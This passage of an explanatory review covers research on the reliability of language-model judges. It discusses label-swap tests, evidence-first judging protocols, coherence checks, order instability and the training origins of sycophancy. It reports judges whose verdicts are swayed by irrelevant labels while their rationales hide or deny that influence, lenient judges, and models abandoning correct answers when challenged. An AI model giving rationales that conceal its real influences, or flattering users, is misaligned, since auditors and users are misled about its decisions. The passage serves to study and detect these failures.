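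The labels also need adjusting. When a model answers from retrieved documents, an unsupported claim may still be true, because the documents might not cover the subject. A judged explanation is complete, so if it doesn't contain a phone number, a judge's claim that it does is false. Ambiguous claims need a fixed rule. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* counts them as faithful in its published results but leaves them out of the "support rate" requested in its prompt, so the same labels can produce two scores.

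A program can search for exact quotations, but a person or another language model has to check paraphrases. If a language model does the checking, its false alarms can outnumber the invented claims it catches. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study in which automated fact checks of hospital summaries agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements. Suppose a checker misjudges 11% of both true and invented claims, and 30 of 1,000 claims are invented. It will catch about 27 of the invented claims but also flag about 107 true ones. About four out of five flags will be false alarms, so a person should review the flagged claims.

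The judge shouldn't check its own work either. Biskupski and Kleber had six models review their own rationales and verdicts and correct any errors. The verdicts became less accurate in nearly every combination of model and prompt.

### Changing a label and reading the reasons

Researchers test the reasons a judge gives for its decision by changing an irrelevant label on the texts and seeing whether the verdict changes. They then check whether the rationale mentions the label.

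Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. When the prompt said that the first answer dated from 2025 and the second from 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. Swapping the dates on the same answers lowered this to 42%. No rationale from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other judge in the study, mentioned the dates.

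A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested three proprietary and three open-weight judges. The labels gave the supposed source or date of each text, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. Each judge compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories, and the study reports two measures:

- The verdict shift rate is, by definition, the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap places. The published figures are actually differences in how often the judge picks the first text, such as 72% − 42% = 30 points.
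- The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly refer to the label.

Opposite changes cancel out in the difference. If ten verdicts flip towards the first text and ten flip away from it, the difference is zero even though 20 verdicts have changed. The published figures therefore give only the minimum share of verdicts that flipped. A shift of 30 points over 100 pairs means that at least 30 verdicts flipped.

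These are the results for stories, with labels for the date (2025 or 1950) and for the author's education (educated or uneducated). Positive shifts favour the newer text or the educated author.

| Judge | Shift from date (points) | Rationales mentioning date | Shift from education (points) | Rationales mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (proprietary) | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
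| Claude 3 Haiku (proprietary) | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B (open-weight) | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B (open-weight) | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Swapping the dates changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts, but none of its 200 rationales mentioned a date.

Some of the study's smaller effects could be noise. Gender labels shifted verdicts by −6 to +4 points with no consistent direction, so GPT-4o's 6-point preference for factual answers labelled as human-written over those labelled as machine-written is weak evidence of bias. Gemma's 45-point preference for stories labelled as human-written is much harder to dismiss as noise, and only 1.5% of its rationales for those verdicts mentioned the source.

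### Do open-weight judges disclose more?

Two of the open-weight judges, Gemma and Qwen, often mentioned the labels when they compared factual answers. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and education in 58%, while Qwen mentioned the date in 57% and education in 76%. The other four judges never mentioned the date and mentioned education at most 7% of the time. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the rationales of open-weight models sometimes reveal more about what influences their judgments.

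But the third open-weight judge, Llama, behaved much more like the proprietary ones, so the difference may have more to do with how developers trained Gemma and Qwen than with their open weights. Those two judges also almost never mentioned the date when they compared stories. Although they did mention it when they chose between factual answers, it still shifted Gemma's choices by 37 points and Qwen's by 32.

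Mentioning a factor isn't always the same as disclosing its influence. Gemma referred to the author's ethnicity in 25% of its rationales for factual answers and Qwen in 46%, although the net shifts in their verdicts were 0 and −3 points. Some of these rationales may have falsely cited ethnicity as a reason for the verdict, while others may only have repeated the label or called it irrelevant. The acknowledgment rate counts all of them equally.

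### Why silence is weaker evidence than an invention

A text search can prove a rationale false if it quotes a sentence that the explanation doesn't contain. A missing influence is harder to interpret because a rationale can be incomplete without being false. For example, a judge may correctly write "the first answer is clearer" when clarity influenced a close decision but the label tipped it.

The prompts in these experiments also included instructions to consider correctness and clarity and to give "a brief explanation of why this response is better". These instructions gave the judge little reason to discuss the label. Nothing in the prompts indicated that the labels were irrelevant, and for a question about science, a reader might reasonably prefer a recent answer.

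Another limitation of the acknowledgment rate is that it covers every rationale, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. A judge whose verdicts flip in 30 of 100 pairs has nothing to disclose in many of the others, so even an honest judge could have a rate well below 100%. Measuring how often judges mention the label in the pairs where the verdict flipped would be more informative.

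Those pairs could also reveal false rationales. If a judge prefers the first answer because it is "more accurate" and then, after the labels swap, prefers the second because that one is "more accurate", at least one of the rationales is false, since the texts haven't changed. If the judge instead praises the first answer's clarity and then the second answer's detail, both statements may be true, and the label has only changed which quality the judge emphasised. Counting direct reversals would give a better estimate of confabulation than counting omissions.

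An omission becomes a confabulation when the rationale denies the influence, as the rationale in the loan example may have done. Omissions without a denial still matter to auditors, because someone who searched Claude 3 Haiku's rationales for signs of bias would have found almost none.

### Five versions of the same comparison

Tapwal and colleagues tested five older open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries that were almost equally good. The same language model had written both summaries in each pair. When two people checked 100 pairs, they called 94 and 92 of them ties. Each judge compared 1,000 pairs under these conditions:

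- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: one summary, here called A, carries a label that says a language model wrote it. The label on summary B names an older kind of program that extracts sentences. (For these pairs the second label was false, despite the name of the condition.)
- Flip: the two labels swap places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry official-looking badges that say nothing about quality.
- Reveal-after: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the original labels and decides again.

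The study also compared three ways of asking for a verdict. The judge either answered directly, considered four criteria first, or followed a stricter protocol called Proof-Before-Preference. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's choices as A / B / tie.

| Method | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 | 960 / 40 / 0 |
| Four criteria | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 540 / 220 / 240 |
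| Proof-Before-Preference | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

The labels affected the judge's direct verdicts. But when the labels were swapped, Gemma still chose summary A 80% of the time, so it wasn't simply favouring the language-model label, which would have led it to switch to B. The other four judges chose A 75% to 100% of the time. The order of the summaries was random, so a preference for one position shouldn't explain the pattern either. The study interprets this result inconsistently. Its main text reports almost no movement towards the flipped label, while its appendix describes strong anchoring. The judges fail the test of cue invariance, but the reason is unclear.

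In the reveal-after condition, judges that gave direct verdicts changed 76% to 85% of them after seeing the original labels. Mistral-7B, however, had chosen A in every pair under both sets of labels, so neither set explains why it changed 76% of its verdicts after the reveal. It may have reacted to the correction itself, much as the judges in *Jagged Judges* gave way when challenged.

Labels had little effect when the two texts were identical. In a separate check, the judges called about 98% of such pairs ties, even though the labels differed.

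### Did the labels change the rationales?

Tapwal and colleagues also compared rationales in cases where the verdict stayed the same with and without labels. They converted each rationale into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and calculated the distance between the two lists:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

The distance is 0 for identical meanings and 1 for opposite ones. The study reports values of 0.75 to 0.81 and concludes that the judges substantially rewrote their reasons. But by this formula, 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is implausible for two rationales about the same summaries. The figures may instead be the share of rationales that changed by more than some threshold. Either way, a change in wording doesn't prove that a rationale is false, since a judge could express the same true reason in two ways.

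A second measure compares the rationale's wording with descriptions of the two labels. It gives 1 if the wording is closer to the description of the label that the condition favours, 0 if it is closer to the other and 0.5 for a tie. Mistral scored highest, at about 0.43, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.25 to 0.35. Both are below 0.5, the score we'd expect from wording that leaned neither way, though Tapwal and colleagues regard them as signs of alignment with the label. Without the same measurement on rationales written blind to the label, we can't conclude from these scores that labels pulled the wording towards them.

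The evidence on verdicts is stronger than the evidence on rationales. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that their rationale measures depend on the choice of scorer and that they ran the experiments without repeated seeds or confidence intervals.

### Evidence before the verdict

Proof-Before-Preference is designed to stop a judge from choosing first and inventing reasons afterwards. The judge starts by writing notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the document or the summaries, and may not yet give a score or verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only these notes, which it can no longer change. The totals determine the verdict, and the judge adds a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

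With this protocol, labels barely affected the verdicts. Gemma called 92% to 94% of the pairs ties in all four conditions, and the other judges were almost as steady. After the reveal, judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, far fewer than with direct verdicts. Only asking them to consider the four criteria helped much less. With that prompt, Gemma's ties fell from 840 to 215 when labels appeared, and most of the other verdicts went to summary A.

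The protocol also did best when Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. Padding moved at most 2% of its verdicts towards the longer summary, compared with 4% to 11% of direct verdicts and 9% to 14% of verdicts from the four-criteria prompt.

However, a judge that called every pair a tie would pass all of these tests. Ties were the right answer for most pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a judge used the evidence carefully or couldn't tell the texts apart. Coarse scores could produce many of the ties, as they did for the judges that Girrbach and colleagues studied. A better test would plant an error in one summary in some pairs and check whether the judge still finds it when the labels are misleading.

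The protocol doesn't guarantee true rationales either, because a judge can invent a quotation in its notes and then base its scores on it. But the notes make inventions easier to catch, because a program can search the source for each quotation before the scoring step and reject any note whose quotation isn't there. The program can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the point the judge draws from it, so someone still has to read the notes that pass.

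## Consistency checks across criteria and between reasons and scores

Someone has to read the explanation carefully to find an invented claim in a rationale. Comparing a judge's outputs with one another takes less work, because a contradiction shows that at least one of them is wrong even when nobody knows the right score.

### A test that looks for negative words

Dussert's search for negative expressions in the reasons for "compliant" verdicts is a simple test of this kind. It is part of govllm, a system that monitors whether chatbots comply with European rules. For each criterion, such as transparency or data privacy, a small local judge answers four true-or-false questions about a chatbot's reply and gives its reasons. "True" always means compliant. For judge j, reply u and question q,

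I(j, u, q) is 1 if the answer is "true" and the reason contains "does not", "fails", "missing", "no", "without" or "lacks". Otherwise, it is 0.

The incoherence rate of judge j on criterion c is the average over N replies with four questions each:

IR(j, c) = Σ I(j, u, q) / 4N.

In one of Dussert's cases, a patient on an anticoagulant asks whether they can also take ibuprofen. The chatbot replies that it has checked and that the combination is safe, although it can cause bleeding. The correct answer to all four transparency questions is "false". Here is an invented set of answers from a judge, with the questions reworded so that "true" is naturally the compliant answer:

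| Question | Answer | Reason | Formula | Real contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply avoid posing as a human expert? | true | "It answers without naming any expert." | 1 | No |
| Does it admit its limits? | true | "It does not mention any uncertainty." | 1 | Yes |
| Does it separate facts from guesses? | false | "It presents a guess as certain." | 0 | No |
| Does it suggest asking a professional? | true | "It omits any advice to see a doctor." | 0 | Yes |

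The formula gives 2/4, or 50%. A careful reader would also find two contradictions, but not the same two. The formula wrongly flags the top row because of the word "without", and it misses the bottom row because "omits" isn't on its list. It would also miss a judge that answered "false" and then praised the reply, because it only checks answers of "true".

False alarms are common. For one judge, phi4-mini, the false-positive rate on transparency was 21.2%, and a filter for harmless negations lowered it only to 13.8%.

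### Four small judges

Dussert tested four open-weight judges with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The first three columns of results come from 864 scored entries per judge, and the last column comes from a separate set of 49 cases with known answers.

| Judge | Incoherent | Reason clearly supports score | Ambiguous | Agreement with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 4.5% | 91.6% | 3.9% | 69.1% |
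| gemma3:4b | 6.5% | 69.1% | 24.4% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 2.5% | 92.6% | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| mistral:7b | 3.6% | 92.7% | 3.7% | 51.5% |

The low incoherence rates, 2.5% to 6.5%, don't seem to come from the formula. The caption of Dussert's table defines the rate as the share of entries that carry a flag but whose score or reason is absent or contradictory. The formula can't count an absent reason, which contains no negative words. It also applies to true-or-false answers, whereas these entries have scores. The rates are therefore a rough sign that outright contradictions were uncommon, but we can't use them to judge how well the formula works.

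Dussert classifies gemma3:4b as incoherent because its reasons clearly supported its scores in only 69.1% of entries. Most of the other reasons were ambiguous. They neither confirmed nor contradicted the score, and are of little use to an auditor. The model's reasons were vaguest for general questions, where only 50.8% clearly supported the score.

Coherence was also a poor guide to accuracy. The judge whose reasons most often supported its scores, mistral:7b, agreed least with the known answers, while gemma3:4b had the second-highest agreement despite its vague reasons. Four judges are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a user can't count on the most coherent judge to be accurate.

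### A default to "true"

Dussert found that when the prompt asked only for "true" or "false", small models tended to answer "true" whatever violations the reply contained. Dussert suggests that training models to be helpful may lead them to associate "true" with a cooperative answer, which would make this tendency a form of unconditional praise.

The format could also explain the result in two ways. In another version of the prompt, the judges systematically chose option A regardless of content, so they may partly have preferred whichever option came first. The wording of the questions could also have confused them. Of the 20 questions in the published checklist, 11 ask whether the reply contains a violation, yet "true" means compliant. A judge that took such a question literally would answer "true" when it saw a violation and describe the violation in its reason. The formula would count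 this as a contradiction, although the judge had only misunderstood the answer format. Researchers could separate these explanations by reversing the meaning of "true" and rewording the questions so that they all ask about compliance or all ask about violations.

Dussert resolved the default by asking judges to look for violations first and then answer in two steps. But the answers remained sensitive to the order of the four questions:

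| Judge and criterion | Original order | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini, data privacy | 77.5% | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| gemma3:4b, transparency | 80.0% | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| gemma3:4b, data privacy | 47.5% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| mistral:7b, data privacy | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

These figures measure agreement with the known answers, and each comes from about ten cases. The study ran each order once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Agreement can also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become wrong as become right. Counting changed answers directly would avoid this second problem and would not require known answers.

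mistral:7b looks like the most robust judge here, since its agreement was identical in all three orders on every criterion. But a judge that always answered "true" would produce exactly the same result. Together with its agreement of 51.5%, this suggests that mistral:7b hardly responded to the replies.

### An auditor that reads the reason and the verdict

A second language model can avoid many of the formula's mistakes by reading the reason as a whole. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B for this. The second model receives the text, the criterion, and the judge's reason and verdict, and decides whether the reason supports the verdict. A "true" verdict passes only if the reason supports every part of the criterion, while a "false" verdict passes if the reason identifies at least one part that the text fails to meet.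 The consistency score is the share of judgments that pass.

In the ibuprofen example, an auditor that followed these rules would accept the harmless "without" and catch the missing advice to see a doctor. It would also be stricter than Dussert about vagueness, because its instructions count a reason as inconsistent if it is too vague to support the verdict.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses GPT-4o in a similar role, to check verdicts on whether a program meets its requirements. GPT-4o labels unclear reasons separately and records the direction of each contradiction, which shows whether a judge approved code it had criticised or rejected code it had praised. This matters for sycophancy because only approval despite criticism suggests leniency.

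Zhang and colleagues used their auditor to compare ways of prompting two open-weight judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, to evaluate answers to medical and scientific questions. In seven of eight comparisons, the judges' reasons were more consistent with true-or-false verdicts than with scores from 0 to 10. This difference may be due more to the test than to the judges. A reason that mentions one serious flaw clearly supports "false", but it could fit a 3, a 4 or a 5, so the auditor has to decide how large a mismatch to accept.

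Consistency was also higher in seven of eight comparisons when the judge gave its verdict before its reason. We'd expect this if the judge writes a reason to fit the verdict it has already given, so the higher consistency may only reflect better rationalisation. The accuracy results fit this explanation. Judges that gave the verdict first recognised more of the criteria that an answer met but caught fewer of those it failed. This format had the best overall accuracy of the three tested in five of eight comparisons, but it is a worse choice for catching flaws.

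The auditor can also pass a judgment that is clearly too generous. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges with experts on students' mathematics, describes two cases in which the judge named the student's key error but still gave too high a score. The experts required certain steps for each mark, while the judge gave credit for a plausible approach or a correct final answer. Whether such a score contradicts the judge's reason depends on the rubric. If the rubric deducts three marks for that kind of error, deducting only one contradicts the reason. If the rubric only lists "overall quality", the score is lenient but consistent with the reason.

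### Predicting the verdict from the criteria

Judges often score several criteria and then give an overall verdict, so we can check whether the verdict follows from the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict, using a five-point scale for all six ratings.

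They fitted a formula that predicts the overall verdict o from the criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + error.

The weights β are those that make the squared errors as small as possible. The share of variance that the criteria explain is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average verdict).

An invented example with two criteria shows the calculation:

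| Explanation | Correctness | Completeness | Actual verdict | Predicted verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The best weights here are one half each, so the prediction is the average of the two scores. The squared errors add up to 4. The average verdict is 3, and the verdicts differ from it by 0, −1, −1 and 2, so the squared differences add up to 6. R² is therefore 1 − 4/6, or 33%, and 67% of the variance is unexplained.

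The table also contains a contradiction that anyone can see without fitting a formula. B is as correct as A and more complete, yet it has a lower overall verdict. If these two criteria are all that should count, no sensible weighting can justify that. (Real studies need many more items than this, since a formula with enough weights can fit four rows perfectly.)

Feuer and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula that included squares and products of the scores. It explained only two to four percentage points more. These are the shares of variance that neither formula explained:

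| Judge | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (proprietary) | not tested | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (proprietary) | not tested | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B (open-weight) | 51.9% | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (open-weight) | 70.8% | 87.4% to 90.5% |

The study's headline figure of over 90% therefore applies to one judge with its reasoning switched off, in one of two runs. The open-weight judges did worse than the proprietary ones, but the study tested only two of each, all from 2025 or earlier, so we can't conclude that openness is the reason.

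Not all of the unexplained variance is incoherence, because the prompt told judges to decide how much each criterion should matter for each request. A judge that did so might rely on correctness for a physics question and style for a poem, and then no single set of weights would predict its verdicts well, even if every verdict made sense.

Missing data may have contributed too. Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference" whenever their program couldn't extract a rating. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's criterion ratings in the two runs without reasoning, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. Replacing real ratings with neutral ones weakens the fit, but failures at that rate can't explain most of a 90% gap. DeepSeek's verdicts probably had little to do with its criterion scores, though a direct count of cases like A and B would be more convincing.

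### When separate criteria become one

Feuer and colleagues also found a second problem, which is that scores on different criteria can be too consistent with each other. In one of their settings, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged across the four judges. If the scores for correctness, safety and style always rise and fall together, the rubric's five criteria are all measuring the same thing.

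Educational researchers call it a halo effect when a rater's general impression of a text influences the scores for separate qualities. But a high correlation between criteria doesn't prove a halo effect. The models in that setting ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. OPT-125M's answers were probably worse on nearly every criterion, so even a perfect judge's scores would have been strongly correlated.

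To separate the two possibilities, we need texts that are good in one respect and bad in another. Here are the scores for correctness and clarity that three invented judges might give to four explanations:

| Explanation | Ideal judge | Judge with one general impression | Judge that praises everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and clear | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| False but clear | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
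| True but muddled | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| False and muddled | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |

Across the four explanations, the ideal judge's two scores have a correlation of 0, while the two scores from the judge with one general impression have a correlation of 1. If the test contained only the top and bottom rows, the correlation would be 1 for both judges and we couldn't tell them apart.

A judge that gives every explanation a 5 on every criterion never contradicts itself, so its scores look coherent. R² can't detect the problem either, because the judge's overall score would presumably also always be 5. R² is undefined when the overall score never varies, since its formula then divides by zero.

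Statistics that measure agreement between scores have the same weakness. Feuer and colleagues used one called Cronbach's alpha, which rises when a judge's scores on different questions move together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues against treating it as a measure of a judge's ability, because errors that cluster together can raise it. The paper recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects texts on each line of the rubric, which does require knowing the correct answers.

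### Changing one quality at a time

A better test is to damage one quality of a text and check which scores change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of damage, each aimed at a particular criterion, and found that language models confused criteria with one another. In the loan example, we could scramble the sentences without changing any facts. The clarity score should fall while the correctness score stays the same. We don't need to know either score in advance, only which quality the edit affected.

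*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies a similar idea to small changes in meaning. Its seven judges scored 0.945 out of 1 for keeping their verdicts when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. They tended to detect when a claim became broader but not when it became more certain. A judge with this weakness might miss a change in the loan explanation from "you may qualify" to "you will qualify", even though that change makes the explanation false.

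Human graders also let general impressions affect separate scores, which is known as the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* estimated this effect by removing the influence of overall essay quality and then checking whether a judge's remaining scores still moved together. When judges and people scored the same essays on the same rubric, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human graders. The 12 judges appeared to show at least as much halo as trained human graders in another comparison, but it used different essays and rubrics for judges and people.

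Asking for each criterion in a separate call halved the halo effect in that study, so part of the effect comes from scoring the criteria together. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B answered "true" more often at every position in the rubric when it judged all the criteria at once, and its reasons supported its verdicts less often. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

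A judge can score two texts separately or choose the better one, and the two methods should agree. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often they don't. If Sx and Sy are the scores of two answers, a pair counts as a conflict when

- Sx is higher but the judge doesn't prefer x,
- Sy is higher but the judge doesn't prefer y, or
- the scores are equal but the judge prefers one answer.

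They also looked for contradictions among several comparisons. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. If it rates A equal to B and B equal to C, it should rate A equal to C. The right-hand column shows the share of groups of four answers that broke one of these rules.

| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons | Groups of four with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (open-weight) | 36.7% | 32.4% |
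| Llama-3.1-8B (open-weight) | 29.7% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (open-weight) | 23.3% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (open-weight) | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 28.0% | 11.7% |

Some of these conflicts are harmless, because a judge using a five-point scale may give two good answers a 4 and still reasonably prefer one. When Wang and colleagues replaced the whole-number scores with finer ones, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for the largest Llama and from 29.7% to 23.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The coarse scale therefore accounts for some of the conflicts, but most remained.

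Ties also cause many of the contradictions within groups, and these can be harmless too. If three explanations are each slightly clearer than the last, a judge might notice only the difference between the first and third and call the other two pairs ties. The procedure added more ties, because each judge saw every pair in both orders and Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. Position bias could therefore show up as illogical preferences.

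The DeepSeek model was by far the least consistent judge in the table, but in *CLExEval* it caught far more failed clinical outputs than Llama-3.1-8B. Although those outputs were quite different from the general answers used here, the comparison is another reason not to treat consistency as a substitute for catching errors.

### Stability when the answers change places

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test called SAGE that also needs no correct answers. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality.

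SAGE's main measure is the share of pairs for which the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places. Feng and colleagues also had judges score each answer separately and checked whether the higher score went to the answer that the judge preferred. Here are five of the 13 judges:

| Judge | Verdict changes with order, easy | Verdict changes with order, hard | Scores match comparisons, hard |
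|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (proprietary) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 9.8% | 33.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (open-weight) | 12.6% | 38.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat (proprietary) | 14.3% | 43.6% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open-weight) | 22.1% | 57.3% | 40.3% |

Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, was more stable than GPT-5-Chat. The judges also ranked differently on the two kinds of consistency. On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable of the 13 but came eighth for matching its scores to its comparisons, while Llama-3.1-8B was the least stable and came third. Perhaps Gemini gave many of the similar answers the same score, which would leave no higher score for its comparisons to match. We can't describe a judge as coherent without saying which of its outputs we compared.

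A second measure counts how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a logical ranking, with ties allowed. It mostly repeats the main measure, although Feng and colleagues present it as a test of overall logic, because every pair whose verdict changes with order requires at least one correction. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict on an average of 57.3% of the 15 pairs per question, which requires at least 8.6 corrections. The published figure is 8.9. The difference is less than one correction for all 13 judges, which suggests that order effects cause most of the illogical rankings.

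Across the 13 judges, instability on SAGE had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known answers. Contradictory verdicts can't all be right, so a very unstable judge must make many errors. But a stable judge isn't necessarily accurate, since one that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on both of SAGE's measures.

### Rubrics that judges write for themselves

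Feng and colleagues suggest that judges are unstable because they change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers. The share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1%, and the number of corrections needed by 11.0%.

A fixed rubric evidently helps, but most of the instability remained. The proposed cause also doesn't fit the main measure very well, because that measure compares two verdicts on the same pair of answers. A judge that changed its criteria only between pairs would still score perfectly. Position bias is a simpler explanation, and a rubric may reduce it by giving the judge something definite to look for. A rubric also can't guarantee correct verdicts, since a judge that writes a poor one will apply it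 to every pair.

### People are unstable too

Feng and colleagues also gave 50 questions to 20 people at graduate level. Their verdicts changed with the order of the pair for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. By these figures, people were about as stable as GPT-5-Chat on easy comparisons and as Qwen3-235B on hard ones.

The comparison with judges is unfair to people, however, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people so that no one would remember an earlier verdict. The human figures include disagreement between two raters, while each model was compared only with itself. A fairer test would show the same person both orders several weeks apart, or compare the verdicts of two different models. The result still matters to anyone who uses human verdicts as the standard for judges. When two answers are close in quality, one person's preference is an unreliable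 label, and a judge that disagrees with it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

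## Evidence on causes from training and model internals

In the loan example, the judge gave a partly false explanation a 5 for correctness. At least four causes could contribute to a judgment like that, and they predict different things:

- **Training on human approval made the model agreeable.** Models should become more sycophantic during the stage of training that uses preferences, and changing the preferences should change the behaviour.
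- **The judge can't detect the error.** Its internal activity should then contain no better information than its scores.
- **The judge has a habit of writing high numbers.** It should keep writing them even when the rubric makes 1 the best score.
- **The judge decides first and writes its reasons afterwards.** Its reasons should then have no effect on the score, and some of them will be false.

Several of these causes could operate in the same judge.

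### What people's preferences reward

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. During pretraining, a base model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses with a label marking the better one.

Preference training became the main suspected cause of sycophancy after Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed which responses people had preferred in a dataset from Anthropic. They described each pair of responses by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to people's choices. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and they also tended to prefer truthful ones. This correlation in the training data doesn't show what a model learns from it.

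Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three such datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in a dataset called Community Alignment.

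Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Their detailed results only partly support this. In Chatbot Arena, the gap favoring agreement was 14.2 points when users made valid factual claims but 23.4 points when they made invalid moral or interpersonal ones. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such invalid claims. A model could therefore learn to flatter from some of this data but not all of it.

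### Comparing models before and after preference training

A few developers release a version of their model from every stage of training, so researchers can check when sycophancy appears. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such model families (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) on three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

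Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3. When they challenged the model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions, it abandoned 12% of them before preference training and 32% afterwards.

Both studies found that preference training made OLMo 3 give way more often when its answers were challenged, and Tülu 3 slightly less often. They differ on the size of the change, perhaps because Yang and colleagues used stronger challenges, which escalated to arguments and citations. OLMo 3 gave way to these challenges 60.5% of the time before preference training and 63.8% afterwards. Since the challenges already overturned most answers before preference training, they may have hidden a change that milder ones would reveal.

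Blank and colleagues also tested the cause directly. About half of OLMo 3's preference data pairs a response from Qwen3-32B, labelled as better, with one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives way to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. After training on these pairs alone, OLMo 3 abandoned 35% of its correct answers. When the researchers swapped the labels but kept the same prompts and responses, it abandoned only 0.6%, so the labels caused the difference.

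However, the data contains no obvious examples of a model giving way, and only 4% of it is multi-turn conversation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also describes a search of OLMo 3's preference data that found almost no sycophancy. The trained model apparently learned a difference between the two Qwen models from text about other subjects. The labels simply favoured the larger model, so nobody had expressed approval of flattery. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't support the popular account in which people reward models for agreeing with them.

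### Two kinds of deference

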